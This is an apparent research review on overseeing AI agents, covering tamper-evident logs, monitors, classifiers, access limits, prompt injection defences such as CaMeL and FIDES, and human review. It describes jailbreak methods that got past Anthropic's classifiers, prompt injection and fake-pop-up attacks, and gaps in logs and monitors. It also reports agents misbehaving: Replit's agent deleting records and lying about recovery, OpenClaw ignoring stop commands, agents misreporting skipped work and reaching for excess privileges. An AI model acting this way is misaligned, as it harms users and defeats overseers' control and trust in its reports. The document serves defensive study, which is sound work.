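An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests testing such a log by picking one important action that an agent took last week and trying to reconstruct it from existing records. The article also recommends that separate software, not the model, decide whether to allow an action and record the decision. An agent that only summarises public documents needs fewer such controls than one that moves money.

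Logs can easily omit the details of a tool call. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that a draft internet standard for agents requires a log to include the action requested, but not details such as the recipient. In Zhao's main example, an invented firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks to confirm in its chat window, and it logs the click. But the firm's policy requires an approval that names the recipient and the file, and the server that issues approvals has no record of one.

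If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the firm's claim. Proving the claim is harder, because an auditor would have to match every email the agent sent that month to an approval.

### Why an agent should not keep its own log

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools. It usually also writes the log, so a fault in the harness can spoil both the work and the evidence of what went wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

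They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 logs looked complete.

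Reading the logs more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked language models and people to identify the altered copies. One model identified 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the originals. Another identified 85 per cent but wrongly flagged 42 per cent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37 per cent of the altered copies.

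A second program that kept its own record outside the harness worked much better. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file the agent changed. Comparing the two records shows which events the harness left out and which logged events never happened. In a test with comparison rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, but SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls in those 15.

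The tasks in these tests lasted at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that the harness can't write to the second record and that whoever runs the second program is honest. In the benefits office, the bank's list of payments could serve as a second record, because the agent can't edit it.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice any change to the text produces a different code. In a hash chain, the code for each log entry also depends on the code for the entry before:

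$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the software joins the two pieces before it applies the hash function $H$. A toy version shows how this exposes a change. Start from 0. For each payment, multiply the previous code by 7, add the amount, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Now suppose somebody changes the second payment in the log from £200 to £100 to hide an overpayment:

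| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Amount after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | 3 | £100 | 3 |
| 2 | £200 | 27 | £100 | 24 |
| 3 | £100 | 95 | £100 | 74 |

If the log still contains the original codes, anyone who recalculates them will find a mismatch at the second entry. The toy function is easy to cheat, since £297 in the second row would also give 27. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry that gives the same code. The method is well established, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to work by Haber and Stornetta on time-stamping digital documents.

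Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code after the change. The sequence 3, 24, 74 is consistent, so checking the chain alone would not reveal the rewrite. To prevent this, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by a language model, regularly signs the latest code or deposits it with a separate service. If the benefits office sent its latest code to an outside auditor every evening, a later rewrite that ended in 74 would not match the auditor's 95. A forger could still rewrite the current day's entries before the evening, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems deposit a code after every privileged action.

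None of this helps if an entry was false when the agent wrote it. An agent that paid £200 but logged £100 would produce 3, 24, 74 from the start, and the auditor would receive 74. The chain also can't reveal a payment that the agent never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another logging design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because it can protect only the events that reach it.

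Dai and colleagues tested this limit. They added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made the harness leave a model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs, while comparison with the second record exposed every falsehood.

Zhao proves that a cleverer check of the same log would not have done better. If the agent's log for a month contains two approved emails, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and not logged it. A check that reads only the log must return the same result in both cases, so it can never confirm that every email had approval.

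### From a flag to a stop

A monitor's flag usually passes through several hands before anything stops. A second program often filters out likely false alarms first. A person then looks at what remains and, if the problem is real, contacts someone with the authority to stop the system. All of this has to happen before the harm does:

$$t_{\text{flag}}+t_{\text{filter}}+t_{\text{review}}+t_{\text{stop}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

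Suppose the agent at the benefits office prepares 300 payments from the wrong file, and the bank collects the batch at 17:00.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16:00 | The monitor flags the batch |
| 16:05 | The second program finishes its check and passes the flag on |
| 16:40 | A caseworker opens the flag and sees the mistake |
| 17:00 | The bank collects the batch |
| 17:15 | The duty manager, who alone can hold payments, answers the phone |

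The monitor, the filter and the caseworker were all correct, but the money still went out. Faster software could save only five minutes. If the caseworker had been allowed to hold the batch, the office would have stopped it with 20 minutes to spare. A late stop still helps somewhat when harm builds up gradually, since it could prevent the same mistake in next week's payments.

The Infosecurity Magazine article describes two incidents with very different response times. At the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that can hide where internet traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government website on 18 June 2026, but the agency responsible, Services Australia, did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. The article doesn't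 separate the time taken to notice the access from the time taken to notify the agency, so weak monitoring may not explain the delay.

Developers sometimes accept later safety checks in exchange for faster answers. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that judges content against a written policy. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that describes how AI companies screen traffic, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs it separately from the main model so that users don't have to wait. The user may then have an answer before the check finishes. That may be acceptable for most conversations, but a payment that is hard to reverse should wait for the check.

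### When almost every alarm is false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. If the monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it flags 9 harmful actions and about 1,000 harmless ones.

If $r$ is the share of actions that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful actions flagged and $f$ the share of harmless actions flagged (the false-positive rate), the chance that a flagged action is harmful is

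$$\frac{rd}{rd+(1-r)f}=\frac{0.00001\times0.9}{0.00001\times0.9+0.99999\times0.001}\approx0.009$$

or just under 1 per cent. If reviewers have time to read 200 flags and choose them at random, they will see on average

$$200\times\frac{9}{1009}\approx1.8$$

of the 10 harmful actions. On about one day in seven they will see none.

This monitor could easily look much better in a test. Given 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, it would flag about 900 harmful ones and one harmless one, so 99.9 per cent of its flags would be correct. Ignoring how rare harmful cases are in real use is called the base-rate fallacy. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of automated alert sorting, cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the fallacy in computer intrusion detection and a 2022 study of security analysts by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, titled *99% False Positives*.

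The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Flags a day | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions reviewers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,009 | 9 | 1.8 |
| The monitor flags every harmful action | 1,010 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Reviewers read 400 flags instead of 200 | 1,009 | 9 | 3.6 |
| A ranking puts 8 of the 9 in the first 200 | 1,009 | 9 | 8 |
| The false-positive rate falls to 0.01 per cent | 109 | 9 | 9 |

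Flagging every harmful action hardly helps, because reviewers don't read most of the flags. Ranking the flags helps a great deal, even if the ranking is fairly crude, because it only has to place the harmful actions in the top fifth of the list. Reviewers can read every flag once the false-positive rate is below about 0.019 per cent. Below that rate, they can find more harmful actions only if the monitor misses fewer. These figures assume that a reviewer recognises a harmful action on sight, which a tired reviewer may not.

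A monitor that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real cases. *Parallax* (2026), which describes a security system for agents, reports that the system's default settings stopped 98.9 per cent of attacks with no false alarms. The strictest settings stopped every attack but flagged 36 per cent of harmless actions.

These are the developers' own figures, and a result of no false alarms means little unless the test was large. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of raising none in 1,000 harmless examples:

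$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$$

### Filters on inputs and outputs

A filter that blocks automatically doesn't need a person to read each flag, but each false alarm denies someone a legitimate answer. The best-documented examples are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one filter checked the user's request and another checked the model's answer. Anthropic trained both filters on artificial examples based on a written list of what to allow and block.

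Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the filters reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, according to *Exstill*. The filters increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

Attackers then exploited the separation between the two filters. They could split a forbidden question into pieces and hide them across a computer program, so the request looked like ordinary code to the first filter. They could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked like a harmless recipe to the second. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an "exchange classifier", a filter that reads the answer together with the request.

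This worked better but used more compute, so they split the work into two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a calculation that takes very little compute because it uses numbers the main model has already produced internally. It screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a separate, more accurate model. In a month of live traffic, the first stage passed on about 5.5 per cent of queries. For every million queries, that would be 55,000, far too many for human reviewers, but the second stage reduced the number blocked to about 500.

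| System | Serious successful attacks found | Share of live traffic refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| First two-stage version | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The second column gives the number of attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, not the share of attacks that each filter caught. In a separate test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts, attacks succeeded about 1.4 per cent of the time against the low-compute first-stage calculation alone. Combining it with the separate model lowered the success rate further, but Cunningham and colleagues chose the weight of each part using the same data they tested the combination on.

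The extra computation clearly fell. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add only about 1 per cent to the computation used by its Claude Opus 4.0 model. There is weaker evidence that this version is also harder to break. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious attacks in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, testers would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time at that rate. The questions and rewards for testers also changed between rounds.

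The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic, and both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

No tester found a single method that got the final version to answer all eight questions in detail. Nobody found one for the first two-stage version during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found such methods with considerable effort and automated tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that outside tests in 2026 found large differences between developers' safeguards.

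Anthropic tested these filters on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the figures don't show how well a filter would catch an ordinary mistake such as the dropped zero.

### The privacy and storage costs of logging

Storing logs is usually cheap. If each of a million daily actions takes up 10 kilobytes, a year of logs comes to about 3.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Keeping a second record to check the logs against at least doubles that. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the second record needed to be at least 1.08 times the size of the logs. The version they stored was 2.78 times the size, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept every copy.

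Running the monitors can cost much more. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by outside users of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, and says this takes significant computing power.

The harm to privacy is harder to measure. A full log at the benefits office would put claimants' earnings, letters and bank details in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read them. Employers can also use logs to track staff. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) include logging among the defences against employees who might steal or misuse an AI company's models. They recommend that companies describe these defences to regulators in confidence, because a public description could help a malicious employee get around them.

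The usual way to protect sensitive information in logs is to keep less of it, for a shorter time, and let fewer people read it. *AuthGuard-R* recommends encrypting sensitive fields, limiting access by role and keeping only what an investigation would need. The design in *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of every entry and lets the operator reveal one event without revealing the others. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields needed to check a particular claim. For the office's payments, those might be the amount, the account and the approval, but not the claimant's letters.

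Deleting old entries would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, avoids this by calculating the chain from a hash of the content instead of the content. After a set period it erases the content but keeps the hash and the decision, so the chain can still be verified. However, a plain hash doesn't hide a simple figure such as weekly earnings, because anyone could hash every amount from £0 to £1,000 and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the office erases that number along with the content.

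Short log retention and restricted access also make failures harder to investigate. If the Australian agency had kept detailed records for only 30 days, it would have erased them almost eight weeks before it learned of the intrusion. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy rules slowed engineers who were trying to find out why Claude's answers had got worse.

The benefits office could keep different records for different periods, within legal limits. If claimants have three months to appeal, it should keep the figures behind each payment for longer than that, but it could delete the agent's draft letters after a few weeks. When somebody reports a fault, the office should keep the related entries until the investigation ends.

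## Do access limits hold when the model is wrong or deceived?

With an access limit, the software rejects a forbidden action without anyone having to step in, whereas logs and monitors help only if someone responds in time. The benefits office's payment tool can pay only the account on record, so it will reject any other account, whether the agent picked it by mistake or because a criminal tricked the agent.

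### An identity for the agent

Access limits depend on two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, for example with a password or secret key. Authorisation determines whether that person or program may do what they ask. Under least privilege, the office would authorise only what the current task needs.

The easiest way to connect an agent is to let it log in as the caseworker who uses it, but this gives it far too much access. The caseworker can approve payments, so the agent could both propose and approve a payment. The log would show the caseworker's name for both steps. If the agent misbehaved, the office couldn't shut it out without also locking out the caseworker.

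Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that agents should get minimal privileges instead of automatically inheriting an employee's (MeriTalk, 2026). Paul Cragg of the company NormCyber recommends giving each agent its own account, with permissions that last only as long as the task (ITPro, *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*). The office might issue its agent a pass that covers one claim and expires after ten minutes.

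The office can't issue passes for agents that belong to other organisations, such as a landlord's agent that writes to ask about the rent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list standards for agent identity among the things that are missing. They also warn that an organisation's controls cover less of the system the more its agents deal with outsiders.

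### Permissions at the benefits office

The office might divide its permissions like this. Reference data are figures that apply to every claim, such as this year's rates.

| Who or what | Read records | Change the instructions | Alter reference data | Propose a payment | Release a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Only the claim it is working on | No | No | Yes | Only the approved amount, up to £250 a week, to the account on record |
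| Caseworker | Claims assigned to them | No | No | Yes | Can approve the agent's proposals but not their own |
| Rates officer | No | No | Yes, if a manager agrees | No | No |
| Software engineer | Invented test records only | Yes, if a second engineer agrees | No | No | No |

The second engineer is there to prevent edits like the one that changed Grok's instructions in 2025.

Suppose the agent misplaces a decimal point and proposes £2,000 a week for someone who should get £200, and a hurried caseworker approves it. The payment tool rejects the payment because it is over the £250 maximum. The agent might then try to raise the maximum in the reference data, but the database rejects the change because the agent's account can't write to it. If the agent tries ten payments of £200 instead, the tool rejects those too, since the caseworker approved a single payment of £2,000. The office loses nothing,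 but the claimant gets no money until somebody reviews the claim.

These limits don't stop errors that fall within them. An agent that proposes paying £200 instead of £100 breaks no rule. If it did the same on 10,000 claims, and caseworkers approved them all, the office would overpay by £1 million a week. A daily cap on total payments might stop some of that, but the office would have to set it high enough for a normal busy day.

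### The Replit deletion

In 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin spent several days building software with a coding agent from Replit. He gave the agent limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. Huang, citing Fortune, writes that on the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and created 4,000 fake user records. It also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. Huang gives no statement from Replit, so these details rest on press reports.

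Lemkin wrote his limits in capital letters, but they were only more text for the model to read, and the agent still had an account that could delete live records. Replit could have had the agent work on a copy of the database, or given it an account without permission to delete. The same bad decision would then have deleted only the copy or produced an error message. Neither measure would have stopped the agent from giving Lemkin false information.

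Huang describes a similar case at Meta, where a researcher asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she shut down the program herself. Read-only access to her email would have been enough for the task.

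### Why a model can't reliably spot a planted instruction

In both of these cases, the agent went wrong without an attacker. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in a document that the model reads. The model receives the document and its user's request as a single stream of text, so those instructions can work like a request from the user. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that there is no known reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input while safely ignoring those in another.

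Developers can train models to resist such text, or add filters to detect it. Willison thinks even a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the 1 per cent it misses.

A rule outside the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. The payment tool compares the same two account numbers whatever the agent has read. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such rules by putting the attacker's command directly into the agent's actions, as if the attack on the model had already succeeded. The result therefore depended mainly on the limits and hardly at all on how well the model resisted.

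The payment rule is simple because the office knows the right account in advance. A rule is harder to write for an agent that must email an address it finds in a letter.

### How CaMeL checks a tool call

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), a design for this harder problem. CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks that record before the agent uses a tool.

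Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to email the payment dates for a claim to the landlord, whose address is in their latest letter. A criminal has forged that letter. It contains the criminal's own email address and a hidden instruction to send the claimant's bank details there as well. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. A planning model reads the caseworker's request but not the letter. It writes a short program that fetches the letter, finds the address, fetches the payment dates and emails them.
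2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the letter and tags it with its source and the people who may read it.
3. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the letter and returns an email address. The hidden instruction can affect its answer but can't add a step to the program, so the bank details stay where they are.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same tags as the letter, because the address came from the letter.
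5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the office's rule that a recipient's address must come from a trusted source. This one doesn't, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the caseworker to approve it.

Willison had proposed the split between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). With the split alone, the system would have protected the bank details but still sent the payment dates to the criminal. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw and added the tags to fix it.

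The planning model treats everything in the user's request as trusted, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies as a gap. If the caseworker pasted the whole letter into the request, the planning model would read the letter's hidden instruction too.

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also tags data and checks a policy before each tool call. Each piece of data has a label that shows whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. Say the caseworker and the claimant may read the claimant's record, while the landlord may also read the tenancy agreement. For a summary of both documents, the permitted readers are

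$$\{\text{caseworker, claimant}\}\cap\{\text{caseworker, claimant, landlord}\}=\{\text{caseworker, claimant}\}$$

so FIDES would not let the agent email the summary to the landlord.

FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole program first. To keep untrusted text away from the planning model, FIDES stores it under a name such as "letter 1", which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the letter to choose its next step, so a second model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the letter reports a change of address. An attacker might turn a "no" into a "yes", but can't fit an instruction into a one-word answer. Costa and colleagues left the restriction on answers out of their tests because most tasks didn't need it.

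### What the protection costs

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers plant instructions in the data and count how often the agent carries them out. They also count how many ordinary tasks it completes when there is no attack.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this claim for security but show a large loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on the banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports one on all four settings.

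| Test | Ordinary tasks completed with protection | Comparison | Successful attacks with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, all settings (Costa and colleagues) | 50% | 84% for an ordinary agent without protection | None |
| CaMeL, banking (Garby and colleagues) | 37.5% | About twice as many for CaMeL without its policy checks | None in the runs that finished |
| CaMeL, all settings (*SecureClaw*) | 30% | 61% for SecureClaw | None in 629 attempts |

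The FIDES percentages are averages across the four settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, but that agent was also subject to policy checks. AgentDojo also recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues dismissed these after inspecting them.

Several of the lost banking tasks fail because the rule works as intended. They tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which a rule against obeying untrusted text forbids. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can declare in its plan, before it reads any untrusted data, that it will trust a particular source. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

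In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers consider this kind of attack beyond what their design can prevent. Tags show where a figure came from but not whether it is right, so they wouldn't catch the benefits office's dropped zero either.

Garby and colleagues also show that much of the security comes from planning first. In 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan would never include. For example, if the user asks only for a summary of recent payments, the plan contains no step that sends money. The policy checks matter mainly for the other 47 combinations.

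Newer models may lose less performance under CaMeL, but also benefit less from it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where several agents divide up the work. They turned off CaMeL's policy checks, so the performance loss came from planning without seeing the data. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

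In a version of AgentDojo for several agents, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9 per cent of the time across models without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. Without CaMeL, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36 per cent of the time, while all 949 attacks on the newer GPT-5.5 failed. This gives some support for working on the model first. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to challenge GPT-5.5, since in a large trial, people who adapted their attacks to their target broke every leading model.

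*ToolFence* (2026), a study of a competing defence, found that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, because it writes programs that are longer than an ordinary tool call.

### What still gets through

An attacker who can't add a step to the plan may still influence which step the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for many possibilities, such as a cookie pop-up. When the researchers put a fake cookie pop-up in an advertisement, the agent followed its plan, clicked to dismiss the pop-up, and went to the attacker's website.

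A policy about email recipients is fairly easy to write, but a policy about clicks is harder because a click might close a window or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The adapted design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

The software that enforces a limit can also contain mistakes. CaMeL tags the values that a program changes, but Garby and colleagues found that a program can reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. Suppose a program sets a marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays "rich" and CaMeL never tags it as secret. The agent may then send the marker to anyone, which would reveal that the balance is high.

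Other gaps appear when agents pass data to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the database, one coordinated the work and one sent messages, and each had its own copy of CaMeL. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the instruction as untrusted data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

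The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and carrying the tags across. After that, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded, but the fix lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Limits on who can use a capability

Developers can limit access for people as well as agents. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and the company plans to widen access through its Daybreak programme.

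Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a request alone leaves out context, and an account that OpenAI has checked gives the model some of it. Access tiers for checked accounts could also help defenders such as Hugging Face, which ran into refusals while investigating the attack on its systems.

But anyone who steals a tester's password gets the tester's access, and an approved tester may have bad intentions. The tiers are also only as strong as whatever stops the public version from answering. If that is mostly trained refusals, a jailbreak could get past them. The tiers limit who can give the model a task, but they don't stop an agent from going beyond the task an approved tester gave it.

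### Allowed steps with a forbidden result

Huang's broader objection is that people approve single operations, while harm often comes from the whole sequence. A log could contain 47 approvals even though no one agreed to the outcome. At the benefits office, an agent might have permission to mark a letter as unanswered, suspend a claim with an unanswered letter, and close a claim that has been suspended for a month. Each step is reasonable, but together they could leave someone homeless because the office lost a letter.

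CaMeL has this weakness because its policies check one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the agent acts. The software maps every route the program could take and tests each one against rules about the order of steps. The office could require that a caseworker speak to the claimant before the agent closes a claim. It could also require that every suspension eventually lead to a decision, which a check on a single call can't enforce.

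If a route breaks a rule, the software shows the planning model where, so that the model can try again. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans. The check also covers only one plan, and closing the claim described above could involve several plans over several weeks.

Permissions can combine across agents too. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations while an organisation is still designing its system. If one agent can read bank details and another can email anyone, the two together can leak those details, although neither can alone.

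Permissions also tend to build up. Somebody gives an agent extra access for an urgent job and forgets to remove it, so the agent may well use it later. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. They did this much more often after a tool had failed. A temporary fault in the office's ordinary search could therefore lead an agent to use an administrator's search that it should never have had.

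Expiry dates would remove forgotten permissions automatically, but they would also interrupt work whenever somebody forgot to renew one the agent still needed. Many organisations seem to put off setting any limits, according to a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (October 2026). Seventy per cent of respondents let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62 per cent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

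Most respondents considered access limits more important than foreseeing every possible threat. But when they named their two main controls, only a quarter chose a defined list of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. While 84 per cent said they knew how their AI systems access data, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 35 per cent therefore said they knew how their systems access data but could not see and audit everything their agents do.

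The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor. The only expert it quotes is Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio. Illumio sells software for restricting access between systems, so it has an interest in the finding that firms neglect such limits. The survey answers are also opinions that nobody checked against the respondents' systems.

Nandakumara's explanation is still plausible. Organisations find it hard to predict what a new agent will need and don't want to break something useful, so they plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He suggests starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would harm the organisation most, listing the three or four things it has to do, and blocking everything else.

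## Does human review catch what the model gets wrong?

Access limits can't stop a wrong payment that falls within them, so organisations usually rely on a person to notice it. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74 per cent depended mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Review before, during and after an action

A reviewer can approve an action before it happens, supervise the agent while it works, or audit the results afterwards. Each job requires evidence that doesn't come from the model's own account, as well as time, competence and the authority to refuse. At the benefits office, that might mean the following:

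| What the reviewer needs | Approval before a payment | Supervision while the agent works | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence | The scanned form, next to the proposed amount | A live list of actions from the payment tool and the database | The bank's records and the original forms |
| Time | Enough to recalculate the amount before the bank collects the batch | Undivided attention, and an agent slow enough to follow | Several days, but not so long that claimants build up debts |
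| Competence | Knows the benefit rules | Can tell early on that the agent has gone off course | Can distinguish a one-off mistake from a faulty rule |
| Authority | Can reject a claim without missing a target | Can stop the agent without asking anyone | Can reopen decisions and get a rule changed |

An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for independent evidence. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which, in 68 per cent of runs, coding agents skipped some of the files they were supposed to review. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the skipped files.

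Developers who use such agents do most of their checking at the end. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Before the agent starts, these developers set limits and often agree on a plan with it. They rarely watch it work, perhaps because they give it small tasks that it finishes quickly. Some who caught an agent going wrong partway found that correcting it didn't help, so they stopped it and started again.

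Developers find the finished code hard to review because they didn't write it. If they ask the agent to fix one fault, they have to reread everything in case it changed something else. To save time, many assume that the agent followed its plan, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Assuming the agent followed its plan means relying on the agent's own account, and so does trusting the tests if the agent wrote them.

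### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Approval fatigue sets in when people answer so many permission requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who leave the work to a machine gradually lose the skills they need to check it, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. A caseworker who hasn't calculated a payment for a year may struggle to spot a mistake in one.

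Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using approvals as training data. Tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce more such summaries and make the next review harder. They don't test this hypothesis.

Many policies require human oversight of algorithms, including the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) objects that most research suggests people can't reliably protect others from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green also argues that requiring oversight without evidence that it works creates a false sense of security, so governments adopt algorithms too readily and the vendors and policymakers responsible for the harm face less accountability. The reviewer may become what Elish calls a "moral crumple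 zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over.

A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues is also discouraging. It found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination can still improve on the person alone. If a caseworker gets 80 per cent of claims right, the model gets 90 per cent, and the two together get 87 per cent, the combination is worse than the model but better than the caseworker. Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. A reviewer who wrongly changes five payments by £1 and prevents one eviction has lowered the office's accuracy, but the office should still want the review.

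### Defects that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined where reviews go wrong by asking 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

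Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
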